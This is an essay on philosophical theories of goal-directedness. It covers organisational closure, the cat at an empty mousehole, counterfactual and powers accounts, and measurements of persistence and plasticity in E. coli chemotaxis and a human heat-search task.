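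The comparison with money is weaker for goals than it first appears. People attribute goals to animals partly to predict them, and a pigeon keeper has as much reason to fear the duplicate falcon as the ordinary one. A defender also can't dismiss the problem as too improbable to matter, because milder versions of it occur in nature. When the first animal born with a useful new reflex uses it to dodge a predator for the first time, the reflex has never benefited that animal or its ancestors. On the strict reading, the animal's dodge has no goal, even though its great-grandchildren make the same movement in order to escape.

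A more promising reply is that the history can be short. As Nahas points out, this kind of explanation doesn't specify when the relevant effects must have happened. The duplicate can learn, so after a few catches it turns partly because similar turns have worked. Even its first turn might be goal-directed if its brain selects movements according to where they are likely to lead. But in that case its present organisation is enough to give it a goal, without any history.

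### Organisms that maintain themselves

Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, look for the goal in that present organisation. They object that natural selection can only act on organisms that already survive and reproduce, so a theory based on selection leaves out the purposiveness of staying alive. In their account, an organism's activity helps maintain the conditions on which that activity depends, and maintaining those conditions is its goal. For example, the heart pumps blood that carries oxygen to the whole body, including the heart. On this view, the duplicate falcon has a goal as soon as its heart starts beating.

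Mossio and Bich require a circle of *constraints*, not just a circle of causes. A constraint channels a process but stays the same while the process takes place. The cylinder of a car engine is a constraint because it makes burning gas push a piston instead of spreading in all directions. The engine doesn't make its own cylinders, but a living cell does make its own constraints. Enzymes speed up the reactions that produce the membrane's material, and the membrane holds the enzymes and their ingredients together. Mossio and Bich call this mutual dependence *closure*.

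Nahas gives the formal definition. Write *i* → *j* when constraint *j* depends directly on constraint *i*. A set *C* of constraints is closed if, for every *i* in *C*,

*j* → *i* for some other *j* in *C*, and *i* → *k* for some other *k* in *C*

In the cell, the membrane depends on the enzymes and the enzymes depend on the membrane, so each satisfies both conditions. But the conditions also hold for the set of all the constraints in two bacteria on opposite sides of the world, since each constraint still depends on another in its own cell and has another depending on it. Picking out a single organism requires a third condition, that a chain of dependence leads from any member of the set to any other.

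### The flame and the water cycle

A candle flame also helps keep itself going. Its heat melts the wax, which climbs the wick, turns to vapour and burns. The hot gas rises and draws in fresh air from below. A flame bent by a draught soon straightens. Yet Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, take it as obvious that the flame is not seeking to preserve its existence when it consumes wax.

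Mossio and Bich are less definite about flames. They class them with hurricanes and other patterns that form when energy flows through matter, and they report that researchers disagree about whether such patterns constrain themselves. Some think they do, because each pattern shapes the flow that sustains it. Others think that outside conditions, such as a candle's wick, wax and air, are enough to determine what happens. Mossio and Bich accept that if a flame does constrain itself, it has a goal in a minimal sense. They would still distinguish it from a cell, because it would produce only one constraint, the flame itself, and its parts would have no functions. This position is consistent, but it means the theory does not firmly exclude the flame.

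The website *Teleodynamics* proposes excluding such patterns because they use up what they depend on. Its example is a whirlpool in a bathtub, which supposedly helps the water drain faster and so brings about its own end. The physics is doubtful. Swirling can empty an upturned bottle faster by letting air in, but in an open tub the column of air narrows the drain and can slow the flow. Either way, the whirlpool does nothing to refill the tub. But mould on a slice of bread also uses up the bread, so using up supplies can't be what rules out having a goal.

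In the water cycle, water evaporates from the sea and forms clouds, rain from the clouds feeds rivers, and the rivers refill the sea. Each stage helps cause the next and, eventually, itself. The philosopher Georg Toepfer has argued that such cycles are teleological systems.

Mossio and Bich disagree because the water cycle does not produce its own constraints. The slope of the ground directs the rivers, and the cycle did not create it. Rivers do change their beds, but the cycle would continue even if they didn't, whereas a cell that stopped renewing its membrane would die. Mossio and Bich can therefore exclude the river without mentioning signals or purposes. Because a cell also depends on things it doesn't make, such as the warmth of its surroundings, they require an organism to produce only some of its constraints. They also allow that ecosystems, and even large climate systems that include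 living things, might turn out to be closed.

Autocatalysis, in which a reaction's product speeds up the same reaction, may be a harder counterexample. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, argues that it meets the definition of *autopoiesis* without having a purpose. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined life as autopoiesis, or self-production, and closure is a later refinement of that idea. Mossio and Bich reply that they know of no clear case of closure in non-living chemistry, outside theoretical models, and that any real case would be on the edge of life. This reply is a little too convenient, because it means that any possible counterexample would count as close to living.

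Maturana and Varela denied that organisms have goals, and Villalobos and Ward think this position is coherent. In their view, a circular organisation does not by itself justify talk of purposes, which scientists do without when they study rivers and lightning. They criticise the *enactive* approach, which accepts much the same description of organisms but concludes that living things have purposes and a point of view. Their argument leaves open whether something else about organisms might justify that conclusion.

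### The torpedo, the thermostat and the salmon

Thermostats and torpedoes do not maintain themselves. A thermostat keeps a room warm but does not repair its own wiring, and a torpedo is destroyed when it reaches its goal. Mossio and Bich therefore call the purposes of artefacts *extrinsic*, because they come from a designer or user, and those of organisms *intrinsic*. They criticise the feedback definition for missing this difference, since it treats a temperature range the same way whether an engineer chose it or an animal needs it to survive. The criticism is fair, but on their view animals and machines no longer have goals in the same sense, and Rosenblueth, Wiener and Nagel had wanted to show that they do.

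Some animal behaviour is also hard to explain on this account. Nahas observes that if the causes of an organism's existence determine its goals, its only kind of goal can be to go on existing. A Pacific salmon swims up a river, spawns and dies. The journey does not maintain the salmon, but it is one of the clearest examples of goal-directed behaviour in nature. Saying that the journey maintains the salmon's lineage would move the goal from the fish to its descendants.

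Bich (2024), in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, agrees that closure is too narrow because it concentrates on how organisms produce their own parts. He instead bases purpose on an organism's ability to control its internal processes and behaviour to maintain itself. This covers more activities, such as regulating body temperature or moving away from danger. But the control still serves maintenance, so the salmon remains a problem for this account.

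### How an action starts, changes and ends

Barandiaran and Rama keep self-maintenance as the most general goal but place many smaller goals beneath it. They also reject the idea that a goal is simply the state in which a system settles. If it were, no system could ever fail, because wherever it ended up would be its goal, and the final goal of every living thing would be to die. Settling also differs from achieving something, since a marble stays at the bottom of a bowl, while a person who has had a drink goes on to do something else.

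They require an action to stand in the right relation to its goal from beginning to end:

- The goal must shape how the action starts. A woman who finds a 50-euro note on the pavement was not walking in order to find it, but she does bend down in order to pick it up.
- While she acts, she must be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to another method. These are the familiar properties of persistence and plasticity under new names.
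- When the action ends, the outcome must make a difference. After a success she moves on. After a failure she tries again, adjusts her method, finds another one, or gives up and turns to something else that serves the same wider goal.

Barandiaran and Rama's main test case is an error that the psychologist Jean Piaget described. An experimenter hides a toy in place A several times, and an infant between 8 and 12 months old finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it in place B while the infant watches. After a few seconds, the infant reaches for A again. Barandiaran and Rama explain this as a conflict between the goal of getting the toy and a habit of reaching toward A. The infant has a goal and makes a mistake in pursuing it, which a theory that equates goals with actual end states could not describe.

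They cite a study in which infants looked more at the people around them just after searching in the wrong place, which suggests that the infants notice the failure. But they found little published evidence of what infants do next if nobody restarts the trial. Experimenters told them privately that some infants go on to search in B. Better observations of this stage would help most, since their theory relies so heavily on what follows a failure.

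| System | What starts it | What it adjusts | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infant | seeing the toy hidden | movements of body and arm | plays with the toy | may search again or give up |
| Torpedo | launch | heading | explodes | may circle and search again until its power runs out |
| Thermostat | the room gets too cold | how long the boiler runs | switches the boiler off | keeps calling for heat |
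| River | rain or melting snow | level and course | merges with the sea | lies in a basin and evaporates |

A river has something like the middle stage, since its water rises behind a bank until it gets past. It lacks the other two stages. Rain sets the water moving whether or not there is a sea to reach, and water that ends up in a closed basin behaves no differently. Reaching the sea doesn't lead to another goal either, since the flow stops only because there is no more slope.

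The machines do better, because a torpedo that circles back after a miss responds to failure, and a thermostat starts and stops the boiler according to the temperature. Barandiaran and Rama can exclude them only by appealing to something besides the order of events. They argue that success and failure mean nothing to a machine, because its goals do not belong to a network of activities that maintains the machine. They will call artefacts "goal-directed" toward ends people set for them, but they reserve "teleological" for self-maintaining agents.

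Their account therefore depends mostly on self-maintenance. They require behaviour to be "initiated as goal-directed", which is circular unless something else explains what a goal is, and their explanation leads back to the self-maintaining network. Their account can cover more cases than Mossio and Bich's, because the network includes an agent's habits and ways of acting as well as its body. A woman who dies rescuing her child may be acting in keeping with the life she has built, even though the act ends it. It is less clear what a salmon could be maintaining on its last journey.

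Barandiaran and Rama also suggest a sign of purposive behaviour that researchers can measure. They expect it to show *pink noise*, a pattern of fluctuation in which slow changes are stronger than fast ones. If *S* is the strength of the fluctuations at frequency *f*, then

*S*(*f*) ∝ 1/*f*

so changes that take ten minutes are ten times as strong, by this measure, as changes that take one minute. Studies of human action have found this pattern. But physicists have also found it in the centuries of records of the Nile's floods, so pink noise cannot tell a person from a river.

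## The cat at an empty mousehole and goals never reached

A cat crouches in front of a mousehole all afternoon, and no mouse comes out. Nearly everyone would say that the cat is trying to catch one. The American philosopher Israel Scheffler used this case against Braithwaite's definition, which requires movement toward the goal under a variety of circumstances. Besides admitting too much, as the stream example suggested, a behavioural definition may also leave something out. Tugby reports that Scheffler found two difficulties: there may be no mouse to catch, and crouching fits many goals besides catching a mouse.

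### No mouse

In its basic form, the definition depends on success, and a cat crouching at an empty mousehole does not succeed. An observer learns that a system is plastic and persistent by watching it reach the same end state from different starting points and despite different obstacles. The philosopher Lowell Nissen therefore called such accounts "trial and success" theories.

A defender of the definition can reply that cats waiting at other mouseholes have caught mice. That reply may work for a hunter that sometimes fails, but not when every attempt fails. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier predicted a planet, later named Vulcan, inside the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers looked for it for about half a century, but it does not exist. Finding Vulcan was clearly their goal, although nobody ever reached it from any starting point.

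Some goals are physically or mathematically impossible to reach. Tugby borrows the philosopher Douglas Ehring's example of Smith, who tries to accelerate a spaceship past the speed of light. Thomas Hobbes spent years trying to square the circle, which means constructing a square with exactly the area of a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that this can't be done.

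The feedback definition, which asks for signals from the goal, has even more trouble with these cases.

### Too many goals

If the defender stops requiring success, something else has to determine what the goal is, because a crouching cat could be waiting for a mouse, a bird or a bowl of cream. Tugby gives the example of his baby son, who must sometimes have cried at night while his parents slept through it. The baby could have been crying for milk, for play or for a cuddle.

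Ordinarily this would just be something the parents don't know. It is a bigger problem for a behavioural definition, which says that having a goal consists in behaving in a certain way. If the baby's behaviour fits three goals equally well, the definition implies that there is no fact about which one the baby had. Someone who regards talk of goals as only a useful heuristic, one of the options Okasha considers, could accept this, but it is harder to accept for someone who wants to say what goals really are.

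Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, addresses a related problem. Suppose a rat that runs through a maze to food always touches the food with its snout before eating and always defecates afterwards. Its behaviour leads to all three events, so we need a way to tell which is the goal. Kodaj replies that touching the food is plausibly part of the goal, and that an experimenter can prevent the defecation while still letting the rat eat. This works for the rat because it gets its food, but it doesn't help with the cat, which has reached no outcome whose parts an experimenter could separate.

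### What the cat would have done

The natural repair is to look at what the cat would have done if a mouse had appeared. Tugby considers a definition along these lines:

*The cat's crouching has the goal of catching a mouse if and only if, if a mouse came out of the hole, the cat would catch it by persistent means.*

A statement about what would happen in other circumstances is a *counterfactual*. In the earlier notation, *V*(*x*) was the set of circumstances in which a system that starts at *x* ends up in *G*. The repair lets that set include circumstances that never occur. Nagel had already used a counterfactual about the blood when he wrote that the kidneys would have acted differently if more water had entered. The definition also avoids circularity because it explains the goal without using words such as "goal" or "intention".

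Philosophers had hoped to explain *dispositions* in the same way. A disposition is a property, such as fragility or solubility, that a thing can have without ever showing it. A sugar lump that stays dry is still soluble, and the obvious explanation is that it would dissolve if somebody put it in water. Explained this way, an electric wire is live if current would flow through any conductor that touched it. The philosopher C. B. Martin found a counterexample, in which a device cuts the power at the instant of contact. Before contact the wire is live, although no current would flow if a conductor touched it. Martin called such a device a *fink*.

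Tugby shows that goals have finks too. Suppose the cat's owner would put down a piece of salmon the moment a mouse appeared, and the cat would turn to the salmon and let the mouse go. Then it is false that the cat would go after a mouse if one appeared, even though the cat is waiting for a mouse. Nissen had described similar cases more than ten years before Martin's article, including a person who wants to unlock a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating.

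David Lewis tried to save the account of dispositions by requiring the object to keep, for long enough, the inner property responsible for the effect. With a similar repair, the cat would catch the mouse if it kept certain psychological and physical properties for the next few seconds. The definition would have to specify which ones. They can't be all of the cat's properties, or it would never pounce. If they include its desire for the mouse, the definition relies on the idea of a goal again. A defender could avoid this circle by naming a state of the cat's brain in purely physical terms, but dogs, torpedoes and thermostats would each need a different state, so the definition would no longer be general.

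### The bird that only wounds

Even if the inner state is held fixed, outside causes can still interfere. Ehring imagined a bird of prey that regularly misses its aim and usually wounds its victims instead of killing them. In one of Tugby's versions of the case, unusual shadows in the bird's habitat disorient it, and nothing inside the bird has to change. If it met a pigeon, it would wound it, so the definition implies that the bird's goal is to wound.

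One could reply that if the bird keeps attacking wounded pigeons but would stop once one was dead, killing is a better candidate for its goal than wounding. This is a good reply, and it fits Barandiaran and Rama's requirement that success and failure lead to different behaviour. But if the bird never kills anything, the reply depends on another counterfactual, about what the bird would do after a kill that the shadows always prevent.

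The bowl of cream raises the opposite problem. If one appeared, the cat would go and drink from it, so a definition based on what the cat would do seems to make cream a goal of its crouching. Lewis described a similar case for dispositions. A foam dish makes a noise when struck, and a man nearby hates the noise so much that he would tear the dish apart if he heard it. The dish would therefore break if struck, even though it isn't fragile.

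A defender could tighten the definition by requiring the present behaviour to improve the chances of reaching the goal. Keeping still beside a hole improves a cat's chances of catching a mouse but not of getting a bowl of cream, which won't run away. The requirement rules out cream as the cat's goal, but not any other small animal that might come out of the hole. It also rules out Smith's goal of passing the speed of light, because nothing he does improves his chances of reaching it.

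Wright's formula deals with the cream more directly, since cats crouch at mouseholes because crouching there has caught mice. But it relies on history, which the behavioural definition was meant to avoid.

### Unless something prevents it

Woodfield, who did not hold the behavioural view, suggested that Braithwaite could deal with interference by adding that the behaviour would have reached the goal if there had been no obstacles and nothing essential had been missing. The salmon and the shadows could then count as obstacles.

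Obstacles are hard to define. Nobody could list everything that might distract a cat. If an obstacle is whatever prevents the outcome, then, as Tugby points out, the definition of goal-directedness means only that the outcome would occur unless something prevented it. That is true of any outcome. A book on a table would get to Paris unless something kept it away, and if the lack of anyone to carry it counts as an obstacle, then by that definition the book has the goal of getting to Paris.

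Appealing to "ideal" or "ordinary" conditions doesn't help much. Tugby discusses another of Scheffler's animals, a dog that is trapped in a cave and paws at the door. Suppose it is freezing outside, and the dog would decide to stay if the door opened and it felt the cold. We can say that the cold makes conditions less than ideal only if we already know that the dog's goal was to get out.

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed a different repair for dispositions, which requires only that the effect would occur in a suitable proportion of cases. If the owner brings salmon in 20 of 1,000 ways a mouse might appear, the salmon hardly affects that proportion. Tugby calls this one of the more promising recent proposals, though he notes that it too may face a charge of triviality. Applied to goals, it handles the cat better than the bird, because the bird might kill its prey in only 5 cases out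 of 1,000. Smith would succeed in no cases, so he would not meet any threshold above zero.

Tugby also asks what makes such counterfactuals true. If the dog would leave the cave *because* its goal is to get out, then the goal explains the counterfactual, and the definition has the explanation backwards. A defender can reasonably reply, at least for machines, that the explanation needn't mention goals. A torpedo would turn left if the ship did because of how wires connect its microphones to its rudder. Perhaps a biologist could give the same kind of explanation using the dog's nerves. But the cat's nerves make it true both that it would chase a mouse and that it would drink cream, so they don't determine whether it is crouching for a mouse or for cream.

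Tugby's case against a counterfactual definition rests on the poor record of the same strategy in two separate debates. None of this proves that such a definition is impossible, and he doesn't claim that it does.

### A representation of the mouse

We could also identify the cat's goal by its inner state. Suppose the cat has a state that represents a mouse. The cat can be in that state when there is no mouse, and the state differs from one that represents cream. Similarly, the astronomers could represent Vulcan, and Smith can represent a speed he will never reach. A river has no such state, so on this view it has no goal, whatever route the water takes.

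According to Tugby, Frederick Adams and R. J. Faber used this idea to improve the feedback definition. Adams held that a feedback system gets its signals from a representation of the target, not from the target itself. In a thermostat, the representation could be the position of the temperature dial. This seems to give the right result for a thermostat that is set to 20°C but holds the room at 12°C, since the dial still points to 20.

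But Adams's theory still needs an account of why that position represents 20°C. If it does so because a person can read the number printed beside it, the goal depends on the reader, whereas according to Adams's theory it was supposed to be in the machine. Without the reader, the dial matters only because of its effect on the boiler. In the faulty thermostat, that effect is to hold the room at 12°C, so we could equally say that the dial represents 12°C and that nothing is wrong. The designer meant it to represent 20°C, but meaning something already involves having a goal, so this answer explains one goal by appealing to another.

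Tugby worries more generally that representing things that don't exist seems to require *intentionality*, the property of being about something. Philosophers often follow Franz Brentano in treating intentionality as the mark of the mental, and few people think a thermostat has a mind. Woodfield argued that the central case of having a goal is an agent with desires and beliefs, and that we say a thermostat has a goal only by analogy.

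The philosopher Jonathan Bennett's *Folk-Psychological Explanations* also begins with beliefs and desires, and holds that a creature with thoughts does whatever it expects will satisfy its desires. Bennett would leave out the thermostat because a single physical explanation covers everything it does, so citing a goal as well adds nothing.

Anyone who takes this route gives up on a single account for animals and machines. This route may also exclude some living things, such as an amoeba that creeps toward food. One could loosen the requirement so that any inner setting that a system compares with its present state counts as a representation. The thermostat would then qualify, but the amoeba still might not if it follows a chemical without comparing anything with a stored target.

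The difficulty of multiple goals recurs in another form even for the cat. Cats also pounce on string and clockwork toys, so the state in the cat's brain might represent a mouse, or it might represent any small thing that moves. Saying that the cat has a representation doesn't settle which, though a theory of representation might.

### A power that may never show itself

Tugby gives up explaining goals in simpler terms. He treats dispositions as *powers*, which are real properties of things and not shorthand for what would happen to them. On this view, salt has the power to dissolve even if it stays dry forever, and being *for* dissolving is part of what makes it that power. The power explains why the salt would dissolve if it were put in water.

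A system's goal is then whatever its plastic and persistent powers are directed at. The cat's power to catch mice is directed at catching them even when the hole is empty. Ehring's bird can have the power to kill its prey even if shadows spoil every attack, provided it has the right body and brain.

The cat also has the power to find cream. Tugby distinguishes active powers, like those of a heat-seeking missile after launch, from latent ones, like those of the same missile in its bay. We could say that the cat's power to catch mice is active this afternoon while its power to find cream is latent. This plausibly explains what could make catching mice the cat's real goal, but the theory gives no way of finding out which power is active when the crouching looks the same.

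Impossible goals are harder to explain, because it is odd to say that Smith has a power to exceed the speed of light. Tugby suggests that Smith might still be directed at doing so, because Tugby thinks that properties can exist even if nothing ever has them. A car, for example, might have the power to move in a certain way on a frictionless surface, although no surface is frictionless. He doubts that this extends to logically impossible goals, such as proving a false mathematical conjecture. Those goals might need a separate account based on intention, and then having a goal would no longer be one kind of thing.

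The theory must also explain why a river has no goal. In Tugby's preferred version, every power is directed at an end, including an electron's power to repel other electrons. Kodaj objects that an electron doesn't strive to repel anything, and that there are no better or worse ways for it to do so. Tugby can agree, because he reserves the word "goal" for powers that are plastic and persistent enough. He contrasts the missile with a marble rolling along the floor, which doesn't return to its course after a push.

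However, a marble in a bowl does return, and a stream does flow around a bank. Tugby is inclined to accept goals even where plasticity and persistence are fairly slight, and he grants elsewhere that a low threshold might count most or even all powers as goal-directed. His theory explains how a goal can go unreached, but it still relies on plasticity and persistence, which the stream shares with the falcon.

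Kodaj argues that the two properties exclude more than critics suppose. A marble gets stuck if there are barriers inside the bowl. A waterfall isn't plastic, because a river diverted at its source won't curve back to the same cliff, and it isn't persistent, because a dam on the cliff keeps the water from the pool below. He is right about the marble, but his argument about the waterfall depends on choosing the pool as the end state. If the end state is the sea, the diverted river may still reach it, and water behind a dam rises until it flows over or around it.

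Kodaj also describes a stronger kind of goal-directedness, which he calls "spooky" because most physicalists would reject it. It requires a plastic and persistent disposition that does not reduce to the properties of the system's parts or of other things. A river presumably fails this requirement, since its course follows from the water, the ground and gravity. But a torpedo fails it too. Whether a cat meets it depends on whether an animal is more than an arrangement of its parts, which is disputed.

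### The lake that never reaches the sea

Water that runs into Utah's Great Salt Lake evaporates there and never reaches the sea. If the definition requires success, the sea isn't that water's goal, but a mouse isn't the goal of the cat at the empty hole either. The defender's reply that other cats have caught mice doesn't separate the two cases, because other streams have reached the sea.

If we loosened the definition to include what would happen in other circumstances, it would count the cat as goal-directed, but it would also count the water in the lake as trying and failing to reach the sea. The cat would have caught a mouse if one had come out, and the water would have reached the sea if enough rain had filled the basin. There is good evidence for the claim about the water, because during the last ice age the lake's much larger predecessor, Lake Bonneville, overflowed into the Snake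 River, whose water flows on to the Pacific.

If we again required a separate part that responds to disturbances, the lake would be excluded, but we still couldn't tell whether the cat was waiting for a mouse or for some other small animal. Barandiaran and Rama hold that an explanation by goals must allow for error, unlike a description of how planets move. The cat failed that afternoon, while nothing went wrong when the lake evaporated. How they behaved, or would have behaved in other circumstances, doesn't explain this difference, so it must come from something else, such as a representation in the cat's brain, the history of its habit of crouching, or its need to eat.

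## The bacterium swimming up a gradient and goal-directedness by degrees

Biologists have worked out most of the steps by which *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium, finds food. Nobody can yet trace what goes on in a cat's brain while it waits at a mousehole, because a cat is so much more complex. *E. coli* is also one of the few living things whose persistence and plasticity anyone has tried to measure.

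### Running and tumbling

*E. coli* swims by rotating several long filaments called flagella. When they all turn the same way, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight *run*. When one or more of them reverses, the bundle comes apart and the cell *tumbles* for a moment, then sets off in a new, largely random direction. Lecuit's lecture slides, *Cellular Motility*, reproduce a track that biologists recorded in 1972. The bacterium made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds and swam at 0.021 millimetres per second, or about ten body lengths per second.

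The bacterium cannot aim a run, but it can change how long the run lasts. It tumbles later when the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising. Suppose that runs up the gradient last 1.2 seconds, runs down it last 1 second, and the two are equally common. At 20 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) per second, each pair of runs takes the cell 24 micrometres up and 20 down, a net gain of 4 micrometres in 2.2 seconds.

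To do this, the cell has to detect whether the concentration is rising. The cell is only about 2 micrometres long, so the concentration barely differs from one end to the other, and it compares concentrations over time instead. When more of the chemical binds to receptors on the cell's surface, the receptors weaken an internal signal that makes the flagella reverse. A slower reaction then adjusts the receptors until the signal returns to its usual strength. This adjustment lags by a few seconds, which gives the receptors a short chemical memory. As a result, the signal stays weak only while the concentration is higher than it was a few seconds earlier.

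A much longer memory would not help, because water molecules constantly knock the cell off its heading. In the liquid used for the 1972 recordings, they would turn a sphere of similar size by about 29√*t* degrees in *t* seconds, or roughly 90 degrees in ten seconds. A measurement older than that would be a poor guide to the cell's current direction.

A speck of dye in a current moves because the current carries it, and the oil droplets that crossed a maze toward acid moved because the gradient produced a pull on them. If an experimenter raises the concentration by the same amount everywhere, there is no gradient to pull such a particle in any direction. Bacteria, however, stop tumbling for a while, as they would on the way up a gradient, and then go back to their usual pattern. The chemical affects when they tumble, but their own motors move them.

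### Swimming toward sugar they cannot use

In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler published experiments showing that bacteria detect chemicals themselves. Many biologists had thought that bacteria instead detect the energy they get from the chemicals. Lecuit reproduces Adler's main results. Adler put a fine glass tube of dissolved chemical into liquid full of *E. coli*, waited an hour and counted the bacteria inside the tube.

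Some usable foods did not attract the bacteria. About 194,000 bacteria entered a tube containing the best concentration of the amino acid serine, beyond the 3,000 or so that wander into any tube. The cells convert serine into pyruvate and readily use pyruvate as fuel, but a tube of pyruvate attracted none.

Mutants that lacked the three enzymes needed to use the sugar galactose still swam strongly toward it, and so did a strain missing the three genes for those enzymes. Adler concluded that a bacterium does not have to use a chemical to be attracted to it, and that being able to use it does not guarantee attraction. He inferred that *E. coli* has at least five kinds of receptor, each for a particular chemical or group of chemicals.

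He and two colleagues had earlier isolated 40 mutants that swam well but did not gather around attractants. The one they studied most closely grew at a normal rate and consumed serine and glucose as usual, but swam at random. So a mutation can remove the bacterium's guidance without affecting its propulsion. In this respect the bacterium resembles the torpedo and not the oil droplet.

Ordinary bacteria feed on galactose, but Adler's mutants can't get nourishment from it, so for them it is at most a sign of food. They succeed if we take their end state to be a high concentration of galactose, and fail every time if we take it to be nourishment. Both descriptions fit the same tracks, so the experiment shows what controls the swimming but not what the goal is. Wright's formula would support nourishment as the goal, since bacteria respond to galactose because their ancestors fed on it, whereas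 a definition based only on present behaviour would support galactose.

### Measuring persistence

Lee and McShea used bacteria to turn persistence and plasticity into numbers. They measure persistence as the tendency to move toward the goal more often than chance would produce:

*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*)

Here *N* is the number of moves, *G* is the number that bring the system closer to the goal, and *R* is the probability that a random move would do so. *P* is 1 if every move brings the system closer and 0 if the system does no better than chance. On an open line, half of all random moves bring the system closer, so *R* is 0.5 and the formula becomes *P* = 2*G*/*N* − 1. Near the edge of a dish, *R* can be higher, because the edge blocks some of the moves that lead away from food at the centre.

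For the bacteria, they took recordings from an earlier experiment. A narrow channel ran from a reservoir of attractant to one without any, so the concentration changed steadily along it. The attractant was MeAsp, which resembles an amino acid but which *E. coli* cannot use as food, so these bacteria too were following a sign with no food behind it. Lee and McShea noted each bacterium's position along the channel every half second and divided the channel, which was 1,022 units long, into bands. In the band from 500 to 600, for example, 13,748 of the 26,303 moves went up the gradient:

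*P* = 2 × 13,748/26,303 − 1 ≈ 0.045

Out of every 100 moves, about 52 went up and 48 went down, a bias of 0.04. Most other bands gave a similar value. The two ends of the channel gave about 0 and 0.16, which Lee and McShea attribute to how they selected tracks. A bias of 0.04 is small, but it appeared consistently across some 265,000 moves and is unlikely to be an accident.

They also tested a person. They hid a heat source under a metal plate marked with a grid of 17 by 9 points, about 2.5 cm apart. The subject started in the middle and moved one finger from point to point until he found the heat, and he did this 40 times. When he was between 3 and 4 units away, 85 of his 120 moves brought him closer. The layout of the grid gave a random mover a probability of 0.442, so

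*P* = (0.708 − 0.442) / (1 − 0.442) ≈ 0.48

On average he first felt the heat from 3.9 units away. Farther out his persistence was lower but still mostly above zero, partly because he could see the edges of the plate and tended to move toward places he had not tried. Beyond 12 units it ranged from −0.24 to 1, but the 1 came from only two moves.

### Measuring plasticity

Philosophers had asked whether a system can reach its goal from different starting points. Lee and McShea point out that on an unbounded line or plane this question excludes nothing, because even a random walker gets there eventually. They ask instead how much longer the path becomes when the system starts farther away. They plot the median path length against the starting distance, fit a straight line with slope *S*, and define plasticity as

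*Q* = 1/*S*

When a system heads straight for its goal, each extra unit of distance to the goal adds one unit of travel, so its *Q* is 1. In the heat search, each extra unit of distance added about 5.67 steps, which gives a *Q* of 1/5.67, or 0.18. The grid made a perfect score impossible for many targets. A heat source 3 points across and 4 up is 5 units away in a straight line, but the finger needs 7 steps to reach it.

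With an arbitrary finishing line at position 300, they found a slope of 1.40 for the bacteria. With the line at position 100, where there was more attractant, the slope was 1.99.

| | Bacteria | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Data | about 265,000 half-second moves | 40 searches |
| Persistence | about 0.04 in most of the channel | 0.39 to 0.48 within 4 units of the heat, 0.09 to 0.26 from 4 to 12 units |
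| Plasticity | 0.71 and 0.50 | 0.18 |

The bacteria have low persistence and high plasticity, while the person has the reverse. Lee and McShea take the results as evidence that persistence and plasticity are partly independent, and that goal-directedness may have several components, as some psychologists believe intelligence does. They do not conclude that bacteria are more plastic than people, because the two tasks were too different to compare.

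They also support this with a thought experiment. One man nearly always moves toward his goal, but in tiny zigzags that make his path very long. A woman mostly makes small random movements, but now and then covers a great distance straight toward the goal. He has high persistence and low plasticity, and she has the opposite, because the persistence formula counts moves without regard to their length.

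The measurements support the claim less well. Imagine a system that moves along a line in equal steps, each with the same probability *p* of being a good one. From distance *d*, it takes on average

*d* / (2*p* − 1) = *d*/*P*

steps to arrive. Its path grows by 1/*P* for each extra unit of distance, so if we used averages instead of medians, its plasticity would equal its persistence. By this rule, bacteria with a persistence of 0.04 should travel about 25 times their starting distance, not 1.4 or 2 times.

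The gap probably arises mainly because the plasticity figures include only bacteria that reached the finishing line while the camera was tracking them. A bacterium that starts far away and arrives within a short recording must have swum fairly directly, and the figures leave out those that wandered off. Lee and McShea acknowledge the omission but see no reason to think it biases the slope. The person's steps were all equal, and his plasticity of 0.18 falls within the range of his persistence values, which is roughly consistent with the rule. So the two measures can differ, but these experiments do not show how often.

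### A perfect score for the marble

Lee and McShea state that their measures cannot be used to decide whether a system is goal-directed. They apply the measures only to systems that people already agree have goals, and they set no minimum score. The marble in a bowl of thick syrup shows why this caveat is necessary.

The marble never moves away from the bottom, so *G*/*N* is 1. If we treat its path as a line on which a random mover would get closer half the time, then

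*P* = (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 1

The marble travels 40 mm when it starts 40 mm away and 20 mm when it starts 20 mm away, so the slope and *Q* are both 1. These are perfect scores, well above those of the bacterium and the person.

In a thinner liquid, the marble might swing past the bottom and get half as far up the other side each time. If it starts at 40 mm, it travels 40 + 20 + 20 + 10 + 10 + ... = 120 mm before it settles, so its plasticity is a third. It spends about 57% of the time moving inward, so its persistence is about 0.14. Thicker syrup would raise both scores to 1, but hardly anyone would say it gives the marble more of a goal.

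One objection is that *R* should take account of the slope, just as it takes account of the edge of a dish. A marble in syrup can only go down the slope, so *R* would be 1 and the formula would give 0/0, which is undefined. Lee and McShea say the measurer's interests determine which conditions to correct for. So the measurer has to decide, before calculating anything, whether the slope is how the marble pursues its goal or merely a constraint on where it can go.

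Lee and McShea allow that someone may discover a threshold that separates goal-directed systems from the rest. No minimum score on these two measures could be that threshold, because one low enough to include the bacterium would also include the marble. The measures also work only if the measurer knows where the goal is and the system moves. The cat at the mousehole doesn't move, so it has no score.

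### Fields that direct what is inside them

The biologist Daniel McShea has also proposed an explanation of what persistent and plastic systems have in common. In *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, Babcock and McShea (2023) describe a goal-directed entity as moving inside a larger physical structure that directs it, which they call a *field*. The gradient around a piece of food is the bacterium's field, and the sound of the ship is the torpedo's. They use the word broadly enough to include an advertising campaign, which directs customers toward a shop.

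The theory explains both properties. An entity can start from many places because the field is present in all of them. A bacterium that bumps into a grain of sand recovers because it is still inside the gradient. Babcock and McShea therefore hold that the direction always comes from outside the entity. When a system seems to direct itself, as when hormones control an animal's growth, they say that a field inside the animal directs smaller parts such as the heart and liver.

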